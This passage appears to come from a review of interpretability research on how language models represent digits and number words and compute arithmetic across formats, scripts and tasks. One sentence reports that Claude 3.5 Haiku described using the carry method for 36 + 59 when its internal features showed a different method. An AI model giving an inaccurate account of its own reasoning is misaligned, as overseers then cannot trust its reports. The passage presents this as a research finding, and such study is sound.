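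Head 9.1 ranked the next number among its top five tokens for 87.37% of numerals and 90.63% of number words, compared with about 3% of each for the average head. These scores don't show that the head treats both formats alike, because the right token need not come first. For 78, its top three tokens were 79, 80 and 81, but for "six" they were "seventh", "eighth" and "seven". The head moves to the right position but doesn't reliably keep the format, much like the head in Pythia that turned "four" into "fourth". For months, it never gave the next month, but sometimes gave the next ordinal, such as "third" after "February". Other components must help to choose the form of the answer.

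Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other sequences. The table gives the model's preference for the right answer when only one circuit was active, as a share of the full model's preference:

| Active circuit | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |

Some scores exceed 100% because the removed components had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit for an unrelated task, identifying who receives something in a sentence, scored below zero on all three sequences, so these results don't come from components that the model uses for every prompt.

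In GPT-2 Small, processing number words seems to require nearly all the components used for digits, plus some others. All but one of the attention heads in the digit circuit also belong to the word circuit. The word circuit works at least as well on digits as the digit circuit does, but the digit circuit loses about half of its effect when applied to words. The extra components may turn words into a form that the shared ones can use, but Lan and colleagues didn't establish what they do. The comparison covers a narrow range of numbers, because GPT-2 Small can't count in words beyond twenty.

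Llama 2 7B has heads with similar roles. Removing one successor head cut performance by 57% on digits, 40% on words and 27% on months. Removing all the heads identified using number words, roughly 80 to 90 out of 1,024, made the model fail to continue any of 50 digit sequences, while removing 100 random heads made it fail on only 3%. The model also failed on every two-digit addition after the targeted removal, but it failed on a third of them after random removals. Some of this damage could come from losing heads that matter for text in general, so these results are weaker evidence than the comparison of circuits in GPT-2.

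### What later studies confirm

Both findings date from 2023 and come from models that are small or old by current standards. Later work supports the shared features better than it supports a standard successor head.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) repeats the successor task in three models with about a billion active parameters, using numbers, ordinals, days and months. All three models solved more than 75% of the sequences, but they relied on different heads. In Pythia 1B, removing the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, though the best match attended mainly to the previous token rather than the current one. In OLMoE, removing the matching heads lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 58. In OLMo 1B, the matching heads were all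 in the first layer, where removing random heads was also very damaging.

The mechanism therefore varies from model to model. This doesn't quite refute Gould and colleagues, who defined successor heads by what their weights do to a token and not by where they attend, so a head could fail the attention test and still increment its input. The newer experiment also left out number words, so it doesn't test the overlap between the formats.

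Many newer models also have features that repeat every 10 numbers, which adds to the evidence for last-digit features. Fu and colleagues trace these features partly to the words that occur near numbers in text. That would help to explain how 7 and "seven" could share features, since the two often appear near similar words.

The closest thing to a modern replication comes from Feucht and colleagues, who asked Llama 3.1 8B calendar questions such as "six months after August". Only 28 of the MLP units in layer 18, about 0.2%, accounted for most of the layer's contribution to ordinary sums in digits. Switching off these units reduced accuracy on those sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The units important for months and weekdays were all among these 28, and each unit responded in much the same pattern across the tasks.

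The researchers also copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". The same method worked for weekdays, which Gould's features couldn't steer. This difference may be because a sum in layer 18 is easier to isolate than the position of a single token.

Months also had their own representation, a circle at the token where the model read them. The model then computed the sum with the base-10 features of ordinary addition, and a circle for the answer appeared at the last token only afterwards, in layers 22 to 25. So the formats were separate at the input, shared during the calculation and separate again near the output. However, this evidence comes from a single model and from a comparison of sums with calendar questions, not of the same sum in two formats.

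### The same directions or the same layout

None of this shows whether digits and words share the same directions in later layers or only have matching layouts. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) developed a test that can distinguish these possibilities, though they applied it to two ways of presenting digits. They gave the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 addition and subtraction problems as text or as pictures of that text. Near the end of the network, they found 22 directions for each kind of problem that largely control the answer. Replacing an activation's position along these directions with the position from another problem usually changed the model's answer to the other problem's answer.

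They then used the directions found for text on the pictures, and the reverse:

| Method | Share of the normal effect |
|---|---|
| Same directions | 53.2% |
| After a rotation | 71.8% |
| After a rotation and one change of scale | 91.4% |
| After any linear map | 96.3% |

Changing the scale without a rotation recovered less than 1%. The two kinds of input therefore had nearly the same layout, but the layout for pictures was about a third smaller and pointed in partly different directions. Similarity measures that ignore rotation would have missed the difference in direction. A picture of 17 + 35 and the typed version don't fully share directions, so it would be risky to assume that 7 and "seven" do.

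In any late-layer comparison, two activations can look alike just because the model is about to write the same digit. To address this, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into 9 that determine the next digit and 13 that the output layer can't read. The 13 hidden directions still identified the right number among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random directions that the output layer also can't read. When two answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the hidden part left that digit unchanged and changed the second one in 77.6% of cases, so the model already represented the rest of the number before writing it. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, behaved the same way.

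Digits and number words pose the opposite problem. A model that is about to write "seven" needs different output directions from one that is about to write 7, and this alone would make the activations less similar. The fall in similarity that Wu and colleagues saw in later layers could come entirely from these output directions, or the other directions could differ too. Removing the output directions first, then trying the swap with and without a rotation, would distinguish these possibilities. Juan and colleagues didn't include number words.

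### How the results fit together

The studies can be reconciled if a model represents digits and number words as partly the same and partly different. Most of the results follow if an activation contains one part for the number and another for the format. A probe for the last digit can work on both 7 and "seven" because it reads the number part. A plot can show two separate, parallel rows because the format part shifts one of them. One attention head can map either token to the next number, and later components can then determine whether the output is 8 or "eight". Closer to the output, the format part grows and the activations for the two formats become less similar.

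This account combines findings from different models: the early features come from Pythia 1.4B, the shared heads from GPT-2 Small, the path through number words from Llama 3, and the parallel layouts from BERT and Qwen2.5. It is best supported for small numbers that have their own word. Shared components also don't guarantee equal skill in both formats. They help with "forty-four plus twenty-two" only if the model first extracts the right values from the words, and the larger circuit for number words in GPT-2 suggests that this takes extra computation.

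The features that digits and number words share also fit oddly with the triple-code model, in which the two formats are linked through the magnitude code. In Pythia, 2, 32, "twelve" and "February" all have the feature for a final 2, although 2 and 32 are far apart in size. Dehaene assigns information about the final digit to the visual Arabic code, where a person can read it from the numeral. The word "twelve" contains no digits, but it still has the feature after the first MLP layer.

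## Arithmetic circuits for problems in digits and in words

A model could represent 7 and "seven" with shared features and still use different components to calculate with them. Several experiments from 2026 therefore compare the circuits models use for the same calculations in different formats. The results seem contradictory at first, because the circuits for digits and English words share only a quarter of their units by one count, but in other tests one format's circuit can almost replace another's.

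### The same problems in four formats

de Varda and colleagues tested 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that produces a chatbot. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions with two or three numbers of two or three digits each. Half of the problems required a carry. Every problem appeared in digits and in three languages:

- 44 + 22 =
- forty-four plus twenty-two equals
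- cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a
- quarantaquattro più ventidue fa

Each prompt also contained one solved example in the same format. The models did much worse with words, especially in Spanish and Italian:

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Units shared with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
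| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

To find the circuits, the researchers applied attribution patching to each problem and the same problem with its signs reversed, comparing the model's own answers to the two. For example, if a model answers the Italian versions with the words for 64 and 20, both wrong, the researchers look for the units that make 64 more likely than 20 when the problem contains "più" (plus). Using the correct answers instead might have identified units that could have produced 66 but that the model didn't use.

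They excluded problems if the two versions had different numbers of tokens or received the same answer. For each format, they averaged each unit's scores over the remaining problems and defined the circuit as the top 1% of units.

### What an overlap of 0.145 means

A Jaccard overlap is usually lower than the share of one circuit that also belongs to the other. If two circuits have $n$ units each and share $s$ of them, the overlap is

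$$J = \frac{s}{2n - s}$$

and the shared fraction of each circuit is

$$\frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

For English, this is 0.29 / 1.145, or about 25%. If each circuit has 1,000 of 100,000 units, the digit circuit shares about 253 units with the English circuit, 145 with the Spanish one and 129 with the Italian one. Two random circuits of this size would share about 10.

Random circuits drawn from the same tenth of the network would share about 100 units, which makes the Spanish and Italian results look less impressive.

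*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a collection of simple rules that individual MLP units carry out. For each of the four operations in digits, it identifies the 200 most important units in every late layer of Llama 3 8B. The average overlap between two operations was 0.54, so their circuits shared about 70% of their units. A change from digits to words may therefore alter a circuit more than a change from addition to division. However, taking the same number of units from each late layer forces the circuits to have the same spread over those layers, which probably raises the overlap.

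The overlap between formats may also be low just because the answers have different forms. De Varda and colleagues measured the units at the last token of the prompt, where some units promote "sixty" and others promote "66". Those units would differ between formats even if the same units add 44 and 22 in both.

The low overlap in Italian could also be a result of the models' failure rather than its cause. The median model got about 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so its Italian circuit mostly reflects how it produces wrong answers. If the model is guessing, the units behind its guesses may have nothing to do with arithmetic.

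Models with more overlap between digits and English solved more of the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the Italian one was not statistically significant with only 13 models. These correlations don't establish causation, because more capable models might have both higher accuracy and more overlap.

### Which word problems a model solves

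A comparison of problems within each model avoids some of these difficulties. For every word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the units in the digit circuit $S$:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i \in S} \text{attrib}_i$$

The loading estimates how much the model's preference between its two answers depends on the units it uses for digits. If words reach the same circuit on only some problems, the model should solve a higher proportion of problems with a high loading than of those with a low loading.

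In English, loading and correctness were significantly correlated in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. In Spanish this held for 11 models (median 0.32) and in Italian for 9 (median 0.29). A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in correctness, so many other things must also affect whether a model answers correctly.

Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low. It rose when the loading was high, but success was still uncertain. The researchers conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. This asymmetry suggests that using the digit circuit may be necessary to solve a word problem but isn't sufficient. The asymmetry is also partly statistical, because an outcome becomes harder to predict as its probability rises from near zero toward one half.

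These scores rely on a linear approximation, so the researchers also patched the activations directly. While a model processed the version with reversed signs, they set the digit circuit's units to their values from the original problem and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. The preference tended to move further on problems that the model had solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. It was much weaker for random units from the same layers.

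The digit circuit therefore affects the answers to word problems, and its effect is larger when the model answers correctly. But the researchers copied activations only between two versions of a problem in the same format. They didn't test whether activating the circuit more strongly would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared loading with other ways to predict success. They trained two probes on 2,000 digit problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied them to word problems. On digits, the probes ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one more than 90% of the time. On words, loading predicted success at least as well as either probe, even though they calculated it without using correct answers. Probes trained on word problems might have done better, but training them would have required correct answers for each format.

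Entropy, a simpler measure, predicted correctness at least as well as loading. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure how to start its answer. Entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian, compared with 11.0%, 5.3% and 6.0% for loading. Computing entropy takes one run of the model, while loading takes two runs and a backward pass. Adding loading to the other measures still improved the predictions in all three languages, so loading isn't just another measure of confidence.

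### Any format's circuit predicts success in the others

The digit circuit might have predicted success in words because the model solves most digit problems, rather than because digits have a special role. To test this in Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues wrote 20,000 new problems and selected 1,600 that the model had solved and 400 that it had failed in each format, so that accuracy was 80% in all four samples.

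Every format's circuit then predicted success in every other format. The digit circuit's loading correlated with success in the three languages at 0.30 to 0.38, and the word circuits' loadings correlated with success in digits at 0.26 to 0.28. Even the Italian circuit predicted success in digits once it came mostly from problems that the model had solved.

Circuits based on failed problems were much less useful. A digit circuit based only on the 400 failed problems had correlations between −0.05 and 0.11 with success in words, while one based on the 1,600 solved problems did as well as one based on the full sample. The smaller sample may explain some of this difference, but the difference also fits the idea that successful calculations share some units across all formats, while failures can happen in many ways.

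### Digit circuits that also work on words

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* takes the circuit found for problems in one format, such as 2 \* 1 + 3, and runs it on problems in the other, such as "two times one plus three". It defines a circuit as the top 2.5% of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, and measures how much of the model's normal preference for the right answer the circuit preserves.

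The last two columns of the table compare each format's circuit with the one found on the problems it had to solve:

| Model | Correct in digits | Correct in words | Digit circuit on words | Word circuit on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 93% | 102% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 88% | 95% |
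| Gemma 2 2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 116% | 63% |

Except in Gemma, the two circuits performed almost equally well, even in Qwen3 1.7B, which solved far fewer problems in words than in digits. Its difficulty with words is therefore unlikely to come from using an entirely different set of connections.

The circuits are less complete than they appear from the percentages. Even on problems in its own format, a circuit usually preserved only 50 to 60% of the model's normal preference, so much of the process took place outside it. In Gemma, the word circuit preserved only 31% on problems written in words, which makes the 116% comparison hard to interpret.

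The circuits may also be shared for reasons other than calculation. In Llama, a separate circuit for spelling out an expression without solving it did 71% as well on digit problems as the digit circuit, and a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" did 40% as well. When the researchers used the smallest circuit that could do each task reasonably well, the spelling circuits became less useful for arithmetic in Qwen3 8B. Some of the transfer must therefore come from connections that help to read numbers or to produce any kind of answer.

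Llama 3.1 8B solved 85.2% of the word problems here but no more than 38% in any language in the experiment by de Varda and colleagues. These problems were easier, with no number above 50, and the model only had to produce the first token of the answer. If the answer was "twenty-seven", "twenty" counted as correct even if the model would have gone on to write "twenty-six".

### Symbols, code and word problems

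Another experiment from July 2026 found much stronger evidence of sharing. The researchers gave three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They covered all four operations and kept only problems that the models had solved. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe could identify the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. The formats also reached this level at the same layer as each other in the smaller models, at layer 18 in the 3-billion-parameter model and layer 14 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

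For each format, the researchers found the most important MLP units in the late layers, then selected the units that were on the list for all three formats. They first replaced the activity of all other late-layer units with averages. With roughly 100 to 500 shared units per layer left intact, the 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as usual on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division required more. When the researchers instead removed only the shared units, performance fell quickly, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

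When a model solved a calculation as a word problem or in code but failed on it in symbols, they also tried copying the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 units per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random units corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from the state of its units. The keep-only and knockout tests support the first claim well, at least for late layers. The repairs are weaker evidence about why a model fails. Late activations from a successful run may already contain the answer, so copying them could correct the output even if the failed run had gone wrong much earlier. The copied units also seem to relate mostly to answers. For addition in the largest model, labels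 linking a unit to the result were about four times as common as labels linking it to an operand.

These labels come from the method in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which sorts units by the pattern they respond to. One unit may respond to results within a certain range, another to odd results, and another to operands with a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. On average, only 30.6% of the shared units with labels had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The rate was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. With randomly shuffled labels, it would have been 5.2% for addition and 2.4% for multiplication.

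So a unit that matters in every format doesn't always respond to the same kinds of pattern. Exact agreement is a strict test because a unit can have several labels, and falling just below the cutoff for one of them in one format breaks the match. A more lenient measure, the overlap between the labels in two formats, averaged 0.75. But shuffled labels scored 0.57 for multiplication, so this measure makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

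The word problems probably contained digits rather than number words. Word problems usually do, and one in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* begins with ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. The accuracies also suggest this. The smallest Llama model solved 48.2% of multiplications as word problems but only 21.0% as symbols, which would be surprising if it had also had to read the numbers as words. If the numbers were in digits, the experiment shows that a circuit can still work when the wording changes, but it doesn't test whether the same circuit handles 16 and "sixteen".

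### Why one experiment finds sharing and the other finds gaps

The difference in operand format could explain much of the contrast. If a word problem contains 44 and 22 as digits, the model can process them as it does in a bare sum, and only has to infer from the text that it should add them. "Forty-four" spans several tokens, which the model must first combine into one value. This extra step is especially likely to make the task harder for Llama 3, which receives 44 as a single token.

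The choice of problems also contributes to the difference between the results. The Llama 3 experiment used only successful runs to find circuits, while de Varda and colleagues included failures, which dominated in Spanish and Italian. When they used samples in which 80% of the problems were solved, their results also pointed to a circuit that the formats share. They didn't report how much the circuits overlapped in these samples, so it is unclear how much of the low overlap comes from failures.

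The experiments also covered different layers. The shared units in the Llama 3 models came only from late layers, where the answer is already becoming readable and processing is less likely to depend on the problem's format. The circuits of de Varda and colleagues could include units from any layer, including some that process the operands before the model has computed an answer.

The two experiments measure sharing differently. The overlap of 0.145 describes how many of the top units two formats have in common. The keep-only test starts with the units common to all formats and checks whether they are enough. A small shared set can pass this test even if each format also has many important units of its own. The label overlap of 0.75 instead compares what the shared units respond to.

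Both experiments examined MLP units only at the last token of the prompt, so they could not show how a model combines "forty" and "four" at the earlier tokens. Many errors on problems written in words may arise there.

### A common calculator or partly separate circuits

One explanation is that the model has a single arithmetic circuit, which problems in digits reach easily and problems in words reach unreliably. Another is that digits and words have partly separate circuits, and the one for words is worse. The first resembles the case of McCloskey's patient, who could compare numbers written as digits but not as words, perhaps because of trouble reading the words. The second is closer to Campbell and Clark's theory, in which each notation can support its own calculations.

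The calendar experiments by Feucht and colleagues give the best evidence for a shared arithmetic circuit. They wrote the number to be added as a word, from "one" to "twenty-four" for months, and Llama 3.1 8B processed it with the same 28 MLP units in layer 18 that it uses for sums in digits. When the researchers switched these units off, accuracy on questions about adding 12 months or fewer fell from 81% to 37%. When they switched off all the other MLP units in that layer instead, it fell only to 78%.

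These questions also show that a model can calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer. For "twenty months after October", the model has to add 20 and 10 to get 30, then convert 30 into June. It often failed at this kind of question, but when the researchers copied the relevant part of its activation into an ordinary sum, the correct total appeared in 63% of the cases where its answer had been wrong. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made an error when converting the total into a month. A similar error could occur when a model has to turn 66 into "sixty-six", though the experiment didn't test this.

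Errors can also arise before the calculation. In Llama 3 8B, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* identifies three attention heads that copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last token, where later MLP layers calculate the result. A head can copy a single-token number from one position, but no single token contains the value of a number such as "forty-four" unless earlier layers have combined its parts. If those layers combine the parts badly, the MLP layers that calculate the result receive the wrong input. In a related finding, *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models calculate better with digits in unfamiliar scripts if the prompt shows which familiar digits they correspond to.

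Models that accept images also use different circuits with similar functions when the same task appears as text or as an image. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same five tasks in both formats. One task was to solve sums such as 56 + 14, either typed or shown in a picture. Across the tasks, the circuits for text and images had an average overlap of only 0.18, after correction for chance. The parts that processed the text or image barely overlapped, while those that produced the answer had an overlap of 0.38.

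Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits between text and images. Swapping the parts that processed the question or produced the answer made little difference, although the text and image versions shared few components. Swapping the parts that read the data greatly reduced performance. They found that the activations for images came to resemble those for text only in later layers, too late for the model to make full use of them. When they copied the later activations back into earlier layers, the gap in accuracy between images and text shrank by about a third on average. So the low overlap between the circuits for digits and words doesn't necessarily mean that a model calculates in two separate ways.

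The common calculator is the better explanation for small sums in Llama 3 models. It accounts for the shared units in layer 18 and for the way each format's circuit predicts success in the others. It also allows the circuits to differ where the model reads a number or writes the answer. The evidence is weaker for other models and for Spanish and Italian, where it is mainly low overlap and moderate correlations. Models could still use separate circuits for larger numbers, because the number words in the calendar questions went no higher than "forty-eight".

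A more direct test would try to repair failed word problems before the model calculates the sum. Researchers could take a model that solves 44 + 22 but fails on "forty-four plus twenty-two", and copy only its representations of 44 and 22 from the successful run into the failed one, a few layers before the sum appears. If the model then wrote "sixty-six", the problem would lie in how it processes the number words. If it still failed, they could copy the sum from a later layer of the successful run to see whether the error came from the addition or from putting the answer into words.

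## Routes between formats and the choice of code by task

Many errors on "forty-four plus twenty-two" may occur when numbers are converted between formats before or after the calculation. In the triple-code model, the task determines which code people use. In this model, people can also convert 7 into "seven" without using its magnitude, as seems to happen in patients who can read numbers aloud but no longer know how large they are. Researchers have tested in several ways whether the task also determines how transformers represent numbers, but they have barely studied how transformers convert digits into words.

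### Whether 199 is close to 200

The digits 911 can be a quantity or just a label, as in the emergency number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* examines how models treat such strings when the prompt doesn't specify which is meant. The researchers asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of two numbers from 0 to 1. Each model rated every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, in both orders.

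The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one has to change, insert or delete to turn one string into the other. The other distance depends on size:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

For positive numbers this is just 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (The researchers add a tiny constant so that the formula also works for 0.) Dividing each distance by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity:

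| Pair | Edits | Similarity as strings | Similarity as sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 200 and 201 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.995 |
| 200 and 900 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 |

If a model compared numbers only by size, 199 and 201 would be about equally similar to 200. Comparing them only as strings would make 199 completely different from 200, and 900 as similar to 200 as 201 is.

The models did something in between. The researchers also wrote the numbers as int(199) or str(199), which in the programming language Python mark an integer and a piece of text. The table shows the average $R^2$ over the six models:

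| Written as | Size alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.726 |
| int(199) | 0.645 | 0.157 | 0.721 |
| str(199) | 0.411 | 0.310 | 0.620 |

Numbers that share digits are often close in size, so edit distance and numerical distance overlap. The increase in $R^2$ from adding edit distance to numerical distance is therefore a fairer measure of the string's contribution. This increase is 0.118 for plain numbers, 0.076 with int() and 0.209 with str().

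So the context changes how much each code contributes, without excluding either. Even with str(), size explains more than edit distance does. This may be partly because the model was still asked how similar "the two numbers" were.

A number's digit string has more influence when the notation is unusual. In base 4, 199 becomes 3013 and 200 becomes 3020. When Llama 3.1 70B rated numbers in this base, the $R^2$ for size fell from 0.78 to 0.34 and the $R^2$ for edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37. The model probably has difficulty computing the size of a base-4 number and relies on the digit string instead.

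The researchers also found both distances inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one probe to predict each distance from the activation at the last token before the rating. Over all pairs up to 500, the size probe's output had correlations of 0.917 with size distance and 0.393 with edit distance. The string probe separated the two less cleanly, with correlations of 0.650 with edit distance and 0.527 with size distance. Because the model gives its rating right after that token, the probes may be detecting its comparison of the two numbers rather than a code for either one.

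The mixture isn't a mistake in similarity ratings, which have no right answer, but it is one in a task that clearly calls for magnitude. In one such task, the models needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The second is much closer, but the first shares two digits with the target. On problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time, and 47% of the time when the numbers had five digits. Stronger models were much better at using magnitude. The 70-billion-parameter version made the wrong choice 11% and 19% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% and 0.41% of the time.

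Hu and colleagues found that models represent the same digit in mostly separate subspaces for different tasks, which also suggests some selection by task. But both sets of results involve only digits, so a model could be selecting between two properties of digit strings without using a verbal code.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

A single addition problem can involve two kinds of number processing. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's MLP layers with interpretable features and mapped how these features influence one another on a single prompt.

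One path estimates the sum. Features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together determine the answer. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum.

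This looks a lot like Dehaene's distinction between approximate calculation, which uses magnitude, and recalling exact facts from memory. The second path amounts to a memorised addition table for single digits. GPT-2 XL has a similar split, using low-frequency Fourier features for the approximate size and high-frequency ones for the exact digit.

In the triple-code model, the approximate and exact systems suit different tasks, and someone who knows a sum by heart doesn't need to estimate it. In Claude, however, the approximate and exact paths run at once, and the exact answer depends on both. The exact path also has no clear link to words. Its features respond to final digits, which Dehaene assigns to the visual Arabic code, and the problem was written in digits. Future work could test whether a question about the approximate sum uses only the approximate path, as the theory would predict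 for people.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in quite different tasks, where no sum is written out. It responds in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ends, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. In the citations, the model predicts the publication year 1995 by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

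The model also has to handle a sum differently when it is an intermediate step rather than the final answer. In (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, as they would if the problem ended there. Features that respond to the type of expression help to direct the 9 into a multiplication instead, and the model writes 27. This is perhaps the nearest counterpart to the control system that Dehaene places in the frontal lobe. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts, and the method leaves out part of what the model computes.

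Asking the model which code it uses doesn't reliably reveal the answer. When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the features showed that Claude had used a different one.

### Getting the numbers to the last token

To add numbers, a model has to combine information from different tokens. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much information has to pass between tokens to do this. They gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, such as 42 + 20 + 15, and removed as many connections between tokens as they could while keeping the answers correct.

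They first replaced each token's activation with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same place. This preserves how the model processes a number such as 42 by itself, and its general preparation for a sum, but removes any information about the other numbers. The model could run this way for the first 15 of its 32 layers. The last token then needed access to the numbers in only the next two layers, and the remaining computation took place at that token without further input from the others. This reduced version solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved.

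Most of the attention heads in those two layers were also unnecessary. The researchers removed 59 of the 64, and accuracy was still 95.5%. Three of the remaining five attended mainly to the first, second and third numbers respectively.

The same route works for some changes of wording:

| Prompt for an addition | Share of normally correct answers preserved |
|---|---|
| The sum of two numbers is | 100% |
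| What is the sum of two numbers? | 100% |
| If you add one number to another, you will get | 99.5% |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% |
| A short Python program | 0.1% |

The full model solved more than 99% of the problems in every row. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that stories and programs need additional components to interpret the text. In a story, the model may have to connect the cookies with their owners before it can select the numbers to add, and the first 15 layers of the stripped-down version can't do that.

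These failures can be reconciled with the evidence that symbols, stories and code share arithmetic units if the wording changes the route to the calculation but not the small group of units at its centre. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found the shared units in the same model. But its test of whether those units were sufficient left all the attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched, so the model could still take in the numbers differently for each format. The overlap between formats was also greatest among the 50 to 100 most important units per layer, and fell as more units were included.

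In Llama, then, the task affects the route. Whether it also affects the code is less clear, because every operand in these prompts was written in digits and took up one token. The route was less distinct in the older models Pythia and GPT-J, where the best versions preserved only 44 to 79% of correct answers.

Testing number words would help show when the model assembles each number. "Forty-four" spreads one value over several tokens, and in the stripped-down model those tokens can't exchange information in the first 15 layers. If that model still solved "forty-four plus twenty-two", the last token would have to be collecting 40, 4, 20 and 2 separately, much as it collects three operands. If it failed, the model probably has to assemble each number earlier.

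### Reading digits in an unfamiliar script

Many writing systems have their own digits. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 1729 is written १७२९. In a test where the digits keep their usual places, conversion only requires replacing each symbol with another. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared conversion with calculation across 20 scripts in four large models from 2024 and 2025.

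| Model | Numbers converted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% |

Llama converted every number correctly in 16 of the 20 scripts but none in Adlam or Myanmar. Smaller models failed almost completely on most scripts. In *ArabicNumBench*, Alhumud (2026) tested 71 models on reading Eastern and Western Arabic numerals and found accuracy from 14 to 99%.

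The four large models' accuracy dropped by about 66 to 87% when the same problems were written in the unfamiliar digits instead of ordinary ones. Misreading can't easily explain this. If a problem contains two numbers, the share of problems spoiled by misreading is at most twice the share of numbers the model misreads, which gives a limit of 16% for Claude and 46% for Llama. Longer numbers may be harder to read than those in the conversion test, but the drop is still much larger than one would expect from misreading.

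A person who can add and can read Devanagari digits would probably convert the numbers first and then calculate. The models have both skills but don't reliably combine them. In triple-code terms, the route between the formats exists, but the task doesn't always activate it.

The effects of different prompts support this interpretation. Telling the models the name of the script made no noticeable difference. Writing the word for the operation, or the whole prompt, in a language that uses the script helped. The most effective prompt also listed which familiar digit each unfamiliar one stood for, even though the models could usually convert the digits without a list. The list may have helped only by getting them to do the conversion.

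Reddy and colleagues estimated these effects with a regression that left out Gemini and the five hardest scripts. Perso-Arabic digits, which did best, reduced the odds of a correct answer to about 28% of those for ordinary digits. Chinese digits, which are also the everyday written words for the numbers, reduced them to 3%. The prompt with the list raised the odds by 79%, which would still leave Perso-Arabic at half the odds for ordinary digits. Each extra token per digit cut the odds by 18%, so part of the difficulty comes from the tokenizer.

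### Giving a count in digits or in words

In the triple-code model, people count with words. A model that did the same might count further when it can answer in words, because it wouldn't have to convert the result. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, compared the two forms of answer. They gave models rows of identical letters, longer each time, and measured the length up to which a model usually gives the exact count. Seven models followed the instructions well enough to compare:

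| Model | Limit when answering in digits | Limit when answering in words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 367 | 295 |
| GPT-5.4 | 212 | 193 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 77 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 32 |

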